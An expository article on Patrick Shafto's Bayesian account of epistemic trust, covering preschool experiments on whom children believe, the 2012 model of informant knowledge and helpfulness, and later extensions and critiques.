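# Patrick Shafto's research on epistemic trust and learning from informants

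## What was known by 2011 about whom children believe

Epistemic trust is the willingness to accept what someone else says as true, or to go to that person for information. Everyone relies on it, and young children more than most. A child cannot find out first-hand that the Earth is round or that germs exist, and has to take the word of someone who may be mistaken or lying. Psychologists call any source that tells or shows a learner something an informant, and since the early 2000s they have run experiments on how children choose between informants who disagree.

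Patrick Shafto, a cognitive scientist and mathematician at Rutgers University–Newark, has worked on a mathematical account of how children choose whom to believe. Its first full version is *Epistemic trust* (2012), which he wrote with Baxter Eaves, then with him at the University of Louisville, and Danielle Navarro and Amy Perfors of the University of Adelaide. They wanted one model to cover a handful of findings about preschoolers, most of them from Paul Harris's group at Harvard.

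### The experiments

Most of these studies share a design that Koenig and Harris (2005) used in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*. Three- and four-year-olds watched a film in which two strangers named three everyday objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The strangers then gave conflicting names to objects the children had never seen. The experimenters asked the children which stranger they would like to ask (the ask question) and what they thought the object was called (the endorse question). Four-year-olds favoured the accurate stranger on both questions, while three-year-olds showed no preference.

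In a second experiment, the unreliable speaker admitted to not knowing the names, and this time both age groups preferred the other speaker. The younger children could therefore discount a speaker who admitted ignorance, but not one who was confidently wrong. Koenig and Harris, who tested 119 children in all, suspected that three-year-olds did not understand false belief, meaning that a person can sincerely believe something untrue.

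Real informants are rarely always right or always wrong, so Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) varied the error rate in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*. To make the two women in the film easier to tell apart, they kept each woman in the same seat, had the experimenter refer to each by the colour of her shirt, and showed the children four familiar objects instead of three. Forty-one children took part in the first experiment and 57 in the second. The figures below are the percentage of choices that went to the more accurate woman. Guessing would give 50.

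| Accuracy of the two informants | Three-year-olds: ask / endorse | Four-year-olds: ask / endorse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% against 0% | 70 / 67 | 84 / 88 |
| 100% against 25% | 65 / 68 | 79 / 80 |
| 75% against 0%, first experiment | 61 / 50 | 85 / 80 |
| 75% against 0%, second experiment | 58 / 55 | 72 / 69 |
| 75% against 25% | 49 / 51 | 53 / 62 |

Three-year-olds beat chance only when one woman had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that children this age distrusted an informant after a single error; when the experimenter asked which of the two women was "not very good" at answering, some of the children objected that both were bad at it. Four-year-olds did better than chance everywhere except on the ask question in the last row. They seem to have kept some sort of tally, but it is less clear what they were tracking. A child who counts errors will have no preference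 between an informant who was right four times out of eight and one who was wrong all four times, while a child who tracks proportions will prefer the first. The experiments did not include that comparison.

The false-belief explanation did not hold up well. Pasquini and colleagues gave the children in the first experiment a standard false-belief test, in which the child learns that a crayon box contains candles and has to say what a newcomer would expect to find inside. Eighteen children got every question on the test wrong but still favoured the accurate informant more often than chance. However, the test was hard, and even the four-year-olds only reached chance on it, so it may have missed some understanding of false beliefs.

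*Choosing your informant* (2009) examined whom children believe when they already know one of the informants. Corriveau and Harris filmed preschool teachers and showed each of 61 children, aged three to five, their own teacher disagreeing with a teacher from elsewhere. At first, all three age groups preferred the familiar teacher, choosing her on 64 to 78 per cent of questions. The children then watched one teacher name four common objects correctly while the other got all four wrong.

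Three-year-olds hardly reacted to whether their own teacher had been right or wrong. Four-year-olds whose teacher had been right now chose her 93 per cent of the time. Those whose teacher had been wrong no longer preferred her, asking her on 45 per cent of trials and endorsing her answer on 52 per cent. Only the five-year-olds preferred the stranger when their teacher had been wrong, asking the teacher on 20 per cent of trials and endorsing her on 15 per cent. Shafto and colleagues later described the four-year-olds as switching to the stranger, which overstates what those children did. Each of these percentages comes from only ten or eleven children.

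In these studies, children could check the informants against words they already knew. Often they can't, and then agreement among informants is one of the few clues left. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed sixteen three-year-olds and sixteen four-year-olds a film of four women sitting behind three strange objects. A voice asked for "the modi", and three women pointed to one object and the fourth to another. Over four trials, the three-year-olds picked the majority's object 2.69 times on average and the four-year-olds 2.81 times. Guessing would have given an average of 1.33.

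Two of the majority then left. The remaining woman and the dissenter gave different names to new objects, and the children still tended to favour the woman from the majority, on 6.75 and 7 of eleven questions, where chance is 5.5. This modest preference held in a second experiment with two women against one, in which the dissenter pointed with both hands so that the same number of fingers pointed at each object. Corriveau and colleagues left open whether children thought the dissenter less reliable or just liked her less.

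The last experiment differs from the others because the children knew that the informant knew the right answer. An experimenter hid candy under one of two cups, and a puppet looked under both while the child watched, then pointed to one. At baseline, according to Shafto and colleagues, four-year-olds followed the puppet every time. After hearing that the puppet was "a big liar" who always told lies, they chose the cup it had not pointed to about 77 per cent of the time. Three-year-olds heard the same warning but continued to trust the puppet.

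This was one of three studies by Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*. In another, three-year-olds preferred the word of a kind informant to that of a mean one, but they could not hear a lone liar and conclude that the opposite was true. Practice doesn't seem to help them much either. Mascaro and Morin (2014), in *Gullible's travel*, describe a 1999 game by Couillard and Woodward in which an adult competing with the child for a sticker pointed to the wrong bowl ten times in a row. The youngest players never learned to pick the other bowl. Mascaro and Morin considered whether three-year-olds lack the self-control to resist a confident speaker, or the concepts to represent a lie, but favoured a third explanation, that they have most of what they need and don't use it because they expect people to be truthful.

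### Ignorance or ill will

A woman who calls a spoon a duck may not know the word, may be playing, or may want to mislead. Pasquini and colleagues conceded that they could not tell which explanation the children had in mind, but they leaned towards ignorance. In a follow-up study, children still preferred the accurate informant a week later, which seemed too long for them to be reacting to a game. Three- and four-year-olds also behaved much alike over that week, even though children's understanding of lies changes a good deal between those ages.

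Neither argument is strong evidence against intent, since a child can remember for a week that somebody is untrustworthy as easily as that somebody is ignorant. Pasquini and colleagues also wondered whether the reason somebody was wrong matters at all. They pointed out that Tony Blair's reputation suffered when nobody found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, even though it remained unclear whether he had misled the public or had relied on faulty intelligence.

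Corriveau and Harris asked children whether an informant who had called a brush a plate "didn't know" or was "just pretending". When the informant was a stranger, 80 per cent of three- and four-year-olds and 70 per cent of five-year-olds chose ignorance. When she was their own teacher, the figures were 60 per cent of three-year-olds, 54 per cent of four-year-olds and 50 per cent of five-year-olds. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the children could not answer that she wanted to trick them. Still, a fair number did not attribute the errors to ignorance, especially when the informant was someone they knew and presumably liked.

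Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that deception is a greater risk to listeners than incompetence. They reasoned that other people are mistaken no more often than we are, but that a speaker's interests seldom coincide exactly with the listener's, and sometimes the speaker does best by deceiving. On this view, a learner who tracked only who knows what would be guarding against the smaller danger.

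Judging what an informant knows cannot replace judging what it intends, or vice versa. If the puppet had never looked under the cups, its pointing would be worthless, but a puppet that has looked and always lies is a perfect guide, because the candy is under the other cup. If four-year-olds had simply treated the liar as unreliable, they would have split about evenly between the cups, and they did not. Tracking intent alone would not easily explain the second experiment of Koenig and Harris, where children passed over a speaker who had openly admitted not knowing and showed no ill will. By 2011 there was evidence for both kinds of judgement, but it came from separate experiments, and nobody had spelled out how a child who sees one wrong answer should weigh ignorance against bad intent as the explanation.

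### Bayes' rule and the choice of evidence

Shafto and colleagues approached this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs based on evidence. The learner starts with a probability for each possibility, called the prior, and multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the new probabilities, called the posterior.

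Suppose a stranger either knows the names of kitchen gadgets or guesses among four names each time, and a learner thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. The stranger then names a gadget correctly. Someone who knows the names would always do this, while a guesser would do it one time in four. Multiplying these probabilities by the initial 50 per cent gives 0.5 and 0.125, so the probability that the stranger knows the names rises to 0.5 out of 0.625, or 80 per cent. A second correct answer raises it to about 94 per cent. A wrong answer would reduce it to zero, which is close to how the three-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' study treated a single error. The probability would fall less if the learner allowed that knowledgeable people sometimes make mistakes.

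The calculation needs the probability of the evidence, which depends on how the evidence came about. Shafto and Noah Goodman took up this point in a 2008 paper on teaching. In a hypothetical row of five flowerpots, there are bulbs either in all five or only in the middle three, and a learner thinks these equally likely. A cat toppling pots at random knocks over the second and fourth, and a bulb rolls out of each. The cat was equally likely to hit those two whichever way the gardener planted the row, so the probabilities stay at 50–50.

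Now the gardener tips out the same two pots on purpose, to show the learner where the bulbs are. If all five pots had bulbs, a helpful gardener would have tipped out one of the end pots, because a bulb there would settle the question. The gardener didn't, so the end pots are probably empty. The same two bulbs therefore nearly settle the question, though they were no evidence either way when the cat found them.

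This is pedagogical sampling, the assumption that an informant chooses what to say or show for its effect on the learner's beliefs. Shafto and colleagues call it communicative sampling in the 2012 paper. The gardener picks pots by thinking about what the learner will conclude, and the learner draws conclusions by thinking about how the gardener picked. This reasoning depends entirely on the gardener's good will. A gardener who had planted all five pots and wanted to keep the bulbs in the end ones would also tip out the second and the fourth. A learner who thought the gardener was teaching would then reach the wrong answer, and be more confident in it than if the cat had been responsible.

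## The 2012 model: judging knowledge and intent together

In Shafto and colleagues' 2012 model, a learner hears an informant name an object and infers what could have led the informant to say that name. The object has a true label, *s*. The informant has a belief about the label, *b*, which the learner cannot see, and says a label, *ℓ*. The informant's knowledgeability, *k*, determines whether the belief is correct. Their helpfulness, *h*, determines whether they share the belief or try to steer the learner away from it. On any one occasion the informant either knows or doesn't, and either helps or hinders. The learner is unsure which, so they assign a probability to each possibility.

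### From a label back to its causes

Bayes' rule connects these quantities:

P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

The left side is the posterior probability of each combination of true label, knowledge and intent. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. Multiplying separate priors for k and h assumes that the learner initially sees no connection between an informant's knowledge and intent.

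When a woman in a film names a spoon, the child already knows the correct label, so the child can learn only about the woman. When she names an unfamiliar gadget, the child treats all the possible labels as equally likely and has to learn about the gadget and the woman together.

Working out how probable the label was takes another step, because the learner has to allow for every belief the informant might hold:

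P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ_b P(ℓ | b, h) × P(b | k, s)

For each possible belief, the learner multiplies the probability that the informant holds it by the probability that someone with that belief and that intent would say ℓ, and adds up the results. Shafto and colleagues assume that a knowledgeable informant always believes the true label, and that an ignorant one is equally likely to believe any label.

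The rule for choosing what to say extends pedagogical sampling to informants who mean to mislead:

P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P(b | ℓ, h)^h

The term on the right is the probability that a listener who hears ℓ will come to share the informant's belief. For a helpful informant, h is 1, and the informant is most likely to say the labels that best convey the belief. For an unhelpful informant, h is −1, which inverts the term and makes those labels the least likely.

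This definition is circular, since the listener's conclusion depends on how the informant chooses and the informant's choice depends on what the listener will conclude. Shafto and colleagues solve it numerically, recalculating until the values stop changing. Suppose there are four labels, A to D, and the informant believes that A is correct. A helpful informant will very probably say A, with a small and equal chance of saying each of the others, while an unhelpful informant will seldom say A.

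### One wrong label

Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, use a cruder rule that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A helpful informant always gives the label they believe is correct, and an unhelpful one picks at random from the other three labels. The example below simplifies the full model by using this rule and treating the informant's traits as fixed.

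A learner thinks a stranger is 60 per cent likely to be knowledgeable and 60 per cent likely to be helpful. The stranger then gives a familiar object the wrong name.

| Type of informant | Prior | Chance of a wrong label | Prior × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows and helps | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows and hinders | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Ignorant and helps | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
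| Ignorant and hinders | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

In the last row, an ignorant informant who wants to mislead still gives the true label one time in four, the same as an honest guesser. This happens by accident, because the informant believes a wrong label three times in four, and in those cases chooses the true one as a decoy one time in three.

The products add up to 0.54. The informant knows the names in only one of the remaining cases, so the probability of knowledge falls from 0.6 to 0.24 / 0.54, or about 0.44. The probability of helpfulness falls further, to 0.18 / 0.54, or about 0.33.

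If the learner instead starts with a prior of 0.9 for helpfulness and still 0.6 for knowledge, the last three products become 0.06, 0.27 and 0.03, which add up to 0.36. After the same mistake, the probability of knowledge is 0.06 / 0.36, or about 0.17, while the probability of helpfulness drops only to 0.27 / 0.36, or 0.75. This learner concludes that the stranger means well but doesn't know the word.

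Repeated errors have a different effect from a single one. Someone guessing among four names should sometimes be right, so an informant who is always wrong probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. After four consecutive wrong labels, the first learner's probability that the informant is knowledgeable has risen back to 0.65, and its probability that the informant is helpful has fallen to 0.21. The second learner still tends to blame ignorance, with knowledge at 0.32 and helpfulness at 0.61.

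### Expectations about people in general

In the full model, an informant can be helpful on one occasion and not on the next. Each informant has a tendency to be helpful, which is the probability of helping on any given occasion, and a separate tendency to be knowledgeable. Shafto and colleagues describe the learner's general expectations about people with a beta distribution, a standard way of spreading belief over values between 0 and 1. For each trait, the distribution's bias is the average tendency the learner expects of a stranger, and its strength is how firmly the learner holds to that average.

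Strength works like a number of imaginary past observations. Suppose a learner could see directly that a stranger was being unhelpful. With a bias of 0.6 and a strength of 1, the learner starts as if 0.6 out of 1 past acts had been helpful. One unhelpful act makes that 0.6 out of 2, so the expected helpfulness falls to 0.3. With a bias of 0.9 and a strength of 3, the same act changes 2.7 out of 3 to 2.7 out of 4, or about 0.68. Real learners only hear labels, so they have to judge how much a wrong label reflects ignorance and how much it reflects intent, as in the example above.

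For the ask question, the model estimates each informant's chance of giving the correct label next time and chooses between them in proportion to those chances. In the simplified example with both priors at 0.6, an informant who has given one correct label has an 84 per cent chance of being right next time, while one who has made one mistake has a 14 per cent chance, which is worse than guessing. The learner would ask the accurate informant 84 / (84 + 14), or about 86 per cent of the time. For the endorse question, the model picks an informant in much the same way and accepts that person's label.

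### Fitting the four-year-olds

Shafto and colleagues looked for the biases that best reproduced four-year-olds' choices in two of the studies, the one that varied informants' error rates and the one with a majority and a dissenter. They kept both strengths at 1 and tried every pair of biases in steps of 0.1. The best fit was 0.6 for both helpfulness and knowledgeability, a moderate expectation that strangers mean well and know what they are talking about.

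The researchers chose the settings for the other two studies by hand to represent what the children had experienced. The table also includes the settings for three-year-olds, which matter for the argument about development.

| Children and study | Helpfulness bias | Knowledge bias | Strength | What Shafto and colleagues fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-year-olds, error rates and majorities | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Both biases |
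| Four-year-olds, their own teacher | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 | Nothing |
| Four-year-olds, puppet described as a liar | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 or 10 | Nothing |
| Three-year-olds, general expectations | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 | Helpfulness bias only |

The paper has two values for the strength in the liar study, 10 in a footnote and 5 in an appendix. The discrepancy probably matters little because the results held over a wide range of strengths.

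Across the four sets of experiments, the correlation between the model's predictions and the four-year-olds' choices was 0.82. The model predicted a preference for an informant who was always right over one who was always wrong, and little or no preference between one who was right 75 per cent of the time and one who was right 25 per cent of the time. It also predicted trust in majorities, because people who are guessing seldom agree. In Eaves and Shafto's example, three informants who each point at random to one of three objects all agree one time in nine, and agree on four trials in a row one time in 6,561. The inference assumes that the informants have not colluded.

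To check for overfitting, Shafto and colleagues fitted the biases to one study and tested how well they predicted the other. Fitting to the error-rate study gave biases of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.7 for knowledge, with an overall correlation of 0.72. Fitting to the majority study gave 0.5 for both, with a correlation of 0.63. The mean squared error rose from 0.02 to 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. The biases stayed reasonably close, which is reassuring, but two parameters are a lot for two studies that together provide about half a dozen group averages.

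The other two studies test the model less severely. Giving the teacher a prior of 0.95 on both traits almost guarantees that the learner will prefer her at first. The model adds that four errors can reverse this preference, a larger shift than the four-year-olds showed. For the liar, setting the bias towards helpfulness at 0.1 largely determines the answer in advance. The model shows that a learner who believes the warning, and knows that the puppet has looked, should choose the other cup. It does not explain how a child gets from the words "a big liar" to a probability of 0.1.

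The same study suggests that 0.6 is too low for helpfulness. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that, before the warning, the model predicted less trust in the puppet than the four-year-olds showed. With two cups and the simplified rule, a learner who is 90 per cent sure that the puppet knows and 60 per cent sure that it is helping should put the probability that it is pointing to the candy at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5, or only 59 per cent, whereas the children all trusted the puppet.

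### Why three-year-olds trust a liar

Three-year-olds mostly behaved like less decisive four-year-olds, but they kept trusting the puppet after the warning. Shafto and colleagues propose that the younger children so strongly expect people to be helpful that one warning makes little difference. When the researchers fitted the model to the three-year-olds, the helpfulness bias was 0.9, up from 0.6. They conclude that children's assumptions about other people's intent may be what changes between three and four.

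The fit supports this less than it seems to. Shafto and colleagues fixed the knowledge bias at the four-year-olds' value, raised the strengths from 1 to 3 by hand, and let only the helpfulness bias vary, so they could not have found that expectations about knowledge also change, or change instead. They also don't explain how they entered the warning for the three-year-olds. If it had replaced the prior, as it did for the four-year-olds, the model would have predicted that both age groups choose the other cup. The explanation works only if younger children discount the warning itself, and the model doesn't derive how much they discount it.

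Shafto and colleagues raise the possibility that three-year-olds don't know what "liar" means. They answer it with an experiment in which nobody mentions lying, reported in *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy* (Corriveau, Meints and Harris, 2009).

In that study, 131 three- and four-year-olds from preschools in and around Lincoln, England, watched one of three films. One film showed the usual pair, a woman who named four familiar objects correctly and a woman who named all four incorrectly. The other two films showed a neutral woman, who only said things like "Let me look at that", with an accurate woman in one film and an inaccurate woman in the other. The children answered the usual ask and endorse questions and also judged how good each woman was at naming things.

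Three-year-olds avoided the inaccurate woman whoever was next to her, but did not reliably prefer the accurate woman to the neutral one. Four-year-olds had a clear preference in all three films. Corriveau and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds assume people are accurate and only keep track of mistakes, while four-year-olds also trust people more for being right. The difference in the age gap between the films was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.07).

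Shafto and colleagues argue that their account predicts this, because a child who already assumes that people are helpful learns little from seeing somebody be right. The worked example can be applied to this study as a rough check, using four labels from each accurate or inaccurate woman and leaving beliefs about the neutral woman at the prior. The table compares the resulting preferences with the children's, counting all three kinds of question.

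| Pairing, with the expected choice first | Three-year-olds: simplified rule / children | Four-year-olds: simplified rule / children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate over inaccurate | 85% / 69% | 92% / 81% |
| Accurate over neutral | 61% / 55% | 68% / 73% |
| Neutral over inaccurate | 79% / 64% | 84% / 64% |

The rule correctly predicts that three-year-olds' preference for the accurate woman over the neutral one is their weakest, but it still predicts some preference. Correct labels add little evidence about her intent, yet with a knowledge bias of 0.6 they should still raise the child's estimate of what she knows. With only 20 three-year-olds in that condition, 55 per cent and 61 per cent are too close to tell apart.

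For four-year-olds, the rule puts the last two rows in the wrong order, and the neutral woman's reply may be the reason. A man in the film had asked her, "Can you tell me what this is called?", and Corriveau and colleagues concede that her reply could have seemed unhelpful. A child who took it that way would think less of her in both pairings, which would move the figures toward the children's answers. It would also mean that four-year-olds noticed something about intent that three-year-olds missed, which would fit Shafto and colleagues' account well.

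Corriveau and colleagues, however, attributed the age difference to a change in how children think about knowledge. They suggested that four-year-olds stop taking accuracy for granted because they are beginning to understand that people can hold false beliefs. A speaker normally needs both knowledge and good will to give a correct label, so a child who expects correct labels may be assuming either or both, and this experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

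Later work makes it less likely that three-year-olds fail with the liar because they cannot think of a statement as false. In *Epistemology for Beginners*, Mascaro and Morin (2015) had an experimenter tell children that a puppet's statement about a hidden object was "not true". Even three-year-olds then worked out where the object was. However, the experimenter openly contradicted the puppet, so the children could choose between two speakers. Children who are only warned about a speaker's character have to work out for themselves that the statement is false. The finding shows that three-year-olds can reject what a puppet has just told them, but it doesn't settle whether they understand the word "liar".

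Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2016), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, found a similar pattern when children themselves had something to hide. Three-year-olds could conceal information and lie in simple settings, but tended to be honest once the same setting gave them a chance to inform somebody. This favours Shafto and colleagues' proposal that the explanation is a difference in expectations rather than a missing ability. However, the expectation seems to be about communication, and not only about whether people are kind.

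An experiment by Palmquist and Jaswal, which Mascaro and Morin describe in their earlier chapter, is also evidence against an explanation based on intent. Three-year-olds watched one adult hide a ball in one of four cups while another looked away. When each adult took hold of a cup, the children could say which adult knew where the ball was. When the adults pointed instead, the children performed at chance, although they still remembered who had hidden the ball. Pointing seems to have made even the ignorant adult look knowledgeable, and a model that keeps expectations about knowledge the same at both ages cannot account for that effect.

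The youngest players of the 1999 sticker game never learned to choose the other bowl, even after the adult had pointed to the wrong one ten times. If a child was sure that the adult knew where the sticker was, each wrong point was evidence that the adult was unhelpful. With a bias of 0.9 and a strength of 3, the child's estimate of the adult's helpfulness would fall from 0.9 (2.7 out of 3) to about 0.21 (2.7 out of 13) after ten wrong points, and the child should have switched bowls well before the end. Either three-year-olds' trust is much firmer than the 2012 settings allow, or something besides a prior about helpfulness kept them from switching.

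Shafto and colleagues say that their evidence for a change in expectations is not definitive and call for more systematic tests. Based on later research, it seems fairly likely that three-year-olds expect more good faith than four-year-olds do. It is much less certain that this is the main change, let alone the only one.

### Liars who sometimes tell the truth

The liar in the puppet study always lies, but Shafto and colleagues note that few real people do. Someone who wants to mislead may tell the truth for a while to gain the listener's confidence. Under the simplified rule, a knowledgeable deceiver never gives a correct label, so a single correct label rules out deception. The full model is less strict because it lets an informant's helpfulness vary from one occasion to the next, but only at random. An informant in this model considers what the learner will believe about the object, but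 not what the learner will believe about the informant. Shafto and colleagues left the latter to future work.

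## How the model has been extended and tested since 2012

The 2012 model dealt with guarding against bad informants, whereas Shafto's earlier work with Goodman dealt with learning from good ones. Over the next few years, Shafto's group argued that both involve the same inference. In the flowerpot example, what the learner concludes about the end pots depends on how much they trust the gardener. If bulbs later turn up in those pots, the learner has reason to trust the gardener less, because the gardener either didn't know about them or was hiding them. By 2015 the group was describing a loop that continues throughout development, in which trust affects what children learn from people, and their experience with people then affects whom they trust.

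Eaves (2014), in *Unnatural pedagogy*, a doctoral thesis that Shafto supervised, argued that children learn to expect informants to be knowledgeable and helpful. This contradicts natural pedagogy, a theory proposed by Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, which holds that infants are born with this expectation. In Eaves's simulations, infants had enough evidence early on to work out that people choose what to show them, and an inborn assumption would not have made learning faster. Both theories predict that young children trust almost everyone and become choosier later.

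Durkin and Shafto applied the idea to schoolwork in 2016, with fourth- and fifth-graders learning decimals. *Trusting Teacher*, a blog post by Schweinhart, a postdoctoral researcher working with Shafto, describes the design. All the pupils saw the same correct and incorrect examples from two informants. In the consistent condition, one informant was always right and the other always wrong. In the inconsistent condition, each was right only some of the time.

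Fourth-graders learned more and had fewer misconceptions with consistent informants, while fifth-graders did better with inconsistent ones. Durkin and Shafto attribute this to prior teaching. In their view, the fourth-graders were too new to decimals to judge every example as well as learn from it, while the fifth-graders knew enough to benefit from checking each one. But the fifth-graders were also older, so age could also explain the difference. The 2012 model doesn't predict the reversal, because it doesn't represent how hard a learner thinks about an answer.

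### Eleven studies in one analysis

The claim that three- and four-year-olds differ in what they expect of people's intentions rested on a few preschool experiments. Eaves and Shafto tested it more widely in an analysis published online in 2016 and in print in 2017. The analysis covered eleven studies of people aged from eight months to adulthood, divided into 24 conditions, most of which had one age group doing one task.

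Infants cannot answer ask and endorse questions, so the studies of infants measured where they looked. In one, 18-month-olds watched a speaker name objects correctly or incorrectly, and Eaves and Shafto assumed that infants look longer at whatever they find less likely. In another, a face on a screen turned towards a corner before an animal appeared. Eight-month-olds followed the face's gaze more when the animal always appeared in that corner than when it did so a quarter of the time. The original paper gave no averages for this result, so Eaves and Shafto measured the bars on its chart.

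They also extended the model to account for the size of a mistake. Calling a lion a tiger, for example, is a smaller error than calling it a clock. Using a network of 4,870 words linked by association, they assumed that an ignorant informant's guess becomes half as likely with each link between it and the right word. The larger the error, the more it therefore suggests an attempt to mislead rather than honest ignorance. In the study they modelled, six- and seven-year-olds preferred the informant who made smaller errors, while four- and five-year-olds had no preference.

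For each condition, Eaves and Shafto tried 4,000 random settings of the model's four parameters (the bias and strength for each trait) and kept the five that came closest to what participants did. This produced a table of 120 rows, with columns for the parameters, the participants' age and culture, the type of test, and whether the informant spoke, pointed, looked or placed a marker.

They then applied cross-categorization, a statistical method that finds which columns of a table depend on each other. It sorts the columns into groups and, within each group, sorts the rows into clusters with similar values. Because many sortings can fit the same table, they ran the procedure 64 times from separate starting points and counted how often two columns landed in the same group. Even with no data, two columns would share a group about 60 per cent of the time, so only a figure well above that is evidence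 of a connection.

The strength of the helpfulness expectation was closely tied to age, while neither knowledgeability parameter showed much sign of varying with age. The parameters fitted for 18-month-olds represented a firm belief that nearly everyone is helpful. By five and a half years, that belief was looser and closer to neutral. Eaves and Shafto concluded that the development is in children's reasoning about intent.

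### Why intent matters more than knowledge in the model

In this analysis, an informant's helpfulness affects their accuracy more than their knowledge does. Suppose there are *n* possible labels, and the learner knows one of the informant's traits but thinks the other is equally likely to be present or absent. Eaves and Shafto calculated that a helpful informant gives the correct label *n* + 1 times as often as an unhelpful one, while a knowledgeable informant does so only *n*/2 times as often as an ignorant one.

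| What the learner knows about the informant | Chance of a correct label, four labels | Chance of a correct label, two labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 62.5% | 75% |
| Unhelpful | 12.5% | 25% |
| Knowledgeable | 50% | 50% |
| Ignorant | 25% | 50% |

With four labels, the ratios are 5 for helpfulness and 2 for knowledge. With two labels, as in the two-cup games, they are 3 and 1, so knowing that a puppet has looked under both cups doesn't help a learner who has no idea what the puppet intends.

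The advantage comes from defining an unhelpful informant as one who tries to mislead. If unhelpful informants were indifferent and named something at random, both ratios would be (*n* + 1)/2 and the two traits would be equally informative. The analysis assumes that children think of unhelpful people as trying to mislead rather than as indifferent, but that is an empirical question.

### How much the analysis can support

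The model has four adjustable parameters, but a condition often has only one or two averages to fit, so very different settings can fit equally well. Eaves and Shafto report one of the five best settings for each condition. The table below groups these settings by average age, for the six conditions with three-year-olds and the eleven with an average age between four and five.

| Bias in the printed settings | Three-year-olds: average (range) | Four-year-olds: average (range) |
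| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.63 (0.24 to 1.00) | 0.34 (0.00 to 0.73) |
| Knowledgeability | 0.48 (0.04 to 0.97) | 0.70 (0.06 to 0.99) |

Estimated helpfulness falls, as Eaves and Shafto say it should. But estimated knowledgeability rises by almost as much, and the ranges are so wide that neither change means much. The full analysis used five times as many rows and looked at whole distributions, so it deserves more weight than these averages. Still, estimates for children of the same age run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so a lack of visible change in knowledgeability is weak evidence that nothing changed.

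Eaves and Shafto acknowledge that the result depends partly on which studies they used. One was the sticker game in which an adult hides a sticker and then points to the wrong place ten times in a row. Because the adult knows where the sticker is, the model can explain the errors only by lowering its estimate of the adult's helpfulness, so any age difference in the game will appear as a difference in helpfulness. They also fitted only the full model, on the grounds that earlier work had ruled out a version that tracks knowledge alone.

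Another difficulty is that younger children in the sticker game were much more likely to find the sticker when the adult placed a marker on the wrong cup instead of pointing to it. If three-year-olds follow misleading pointing because they think people are helpful, they should follow a misleading marker too. The model accommodates the difference with separate settings for pointing and markers. Eaves and Shafto suggest that children associate pointing with helpful communication, which is close to Mascaro and colleagues' conclusion about children's optimism.

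They list 24 excluded studies, more than twice as many as they included. Most would have required extra assumptions, such as how children think expertise is distributed, or how they interpret an informant who sounds confident or admits to not knowing. They also excluded studies in which an experimenter described an informant's character, including the "big liar" experiment that had prompted the 2012 claim about intent. The exclusions are reasonable for a model that takes only labels and points as evidence, but they remove many of the tasks in which children's reasoning about knowledge would be most likely to develop.

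### Deferring to a group

Eaves and Shafto included one of the eleven studies partly because they thought the model should fail on it. Each of three informants tapped a cookie with a hard plastic tool and with a tool made of fuzzy balls. Neither tool broke the cookie, and each informant then said they would need the fuzzy one. Caucasian-American and Asian-American children were equally willing to dismiss this advice from a single informant, but Asian-American children were more likely to follow it when all three gave it.

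The model could not reproduce that deference, which the original researchers had attributed to a wish not to seem deviant. Eaves and Shafto took the failure as a sign that the model was correctly limited to epistemic behaviour. They cite another experiment in which children agreed with a group that the shorter of two lines was the longer, but then used the longer line to build a bridge for a toy bunny. This is good evidence that children can go along with a group without believing it.

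The model's failure is poor evidence because, given its assumptions, it could not have succeeded. Eaves and Shafto assumed that the two tools were equally likely to be the right one and that the informants were independent. Under these assumptions, if one endorsement makes a learner favour the hard tool, three can only strengthen that preference.

A learner might start out 89 per cent sure that the hard tool is right, matching the share of young children who chose it in earlier research. If each endorsement tripled the odds in favour of the fuzzy tool, this learner would think the fuzzy tool 27 per cent likely to be right after one endorsement and 77 per cent likely after three. Deferring to the group but not to one person can therefore be a sensible response to evidence. Eaves and Shafto kept the Asian-American children in the final table, despite their rule that the model had to account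 for any study they included.

### When an adult asks again

Shafto also worked on a case in which the informant doesn't tell the child anything. Young children often change their answer when an adult repeats a question. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) proposed that children reasonably conclude that an adult who knew the answer was right would probably have said so. Other researchers had tended to blame poor memory or confusion.

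They checked this against recordings of mothers talking with children aged two to six. Coders could verify 84 of the answers that had received a follow-up. Mothers responded with a neutral question to 8 per cent of the correct answers and 35 per cent of the incorrect ones. If children's guesses are right half the time, a guess followed by a neutral question has about an 80 per cent chance of being wrong. This inference doesn't hold when the adult doesn't know the answer.

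In the experiments, four- and five-year-olds guessed which of two cups held a sticker or, in some versions of the third experiment, which of two blocks would start a machine. The experimenter, who either knew the answer or said she didn't, then asked, "Is that your final guess?"

| Experiment | Changed answer, adult knew | Changed answer, adult didn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: children first saw her question wrong answers and praise right ones | 14 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
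| 2: practice rounds with praise only | 12 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| 3: practice rounds with praise and correction | 22 of 36 | 13 of 36 |
| 4: no practice | 14 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| All four | 62 of 112 | 31 of 112 |

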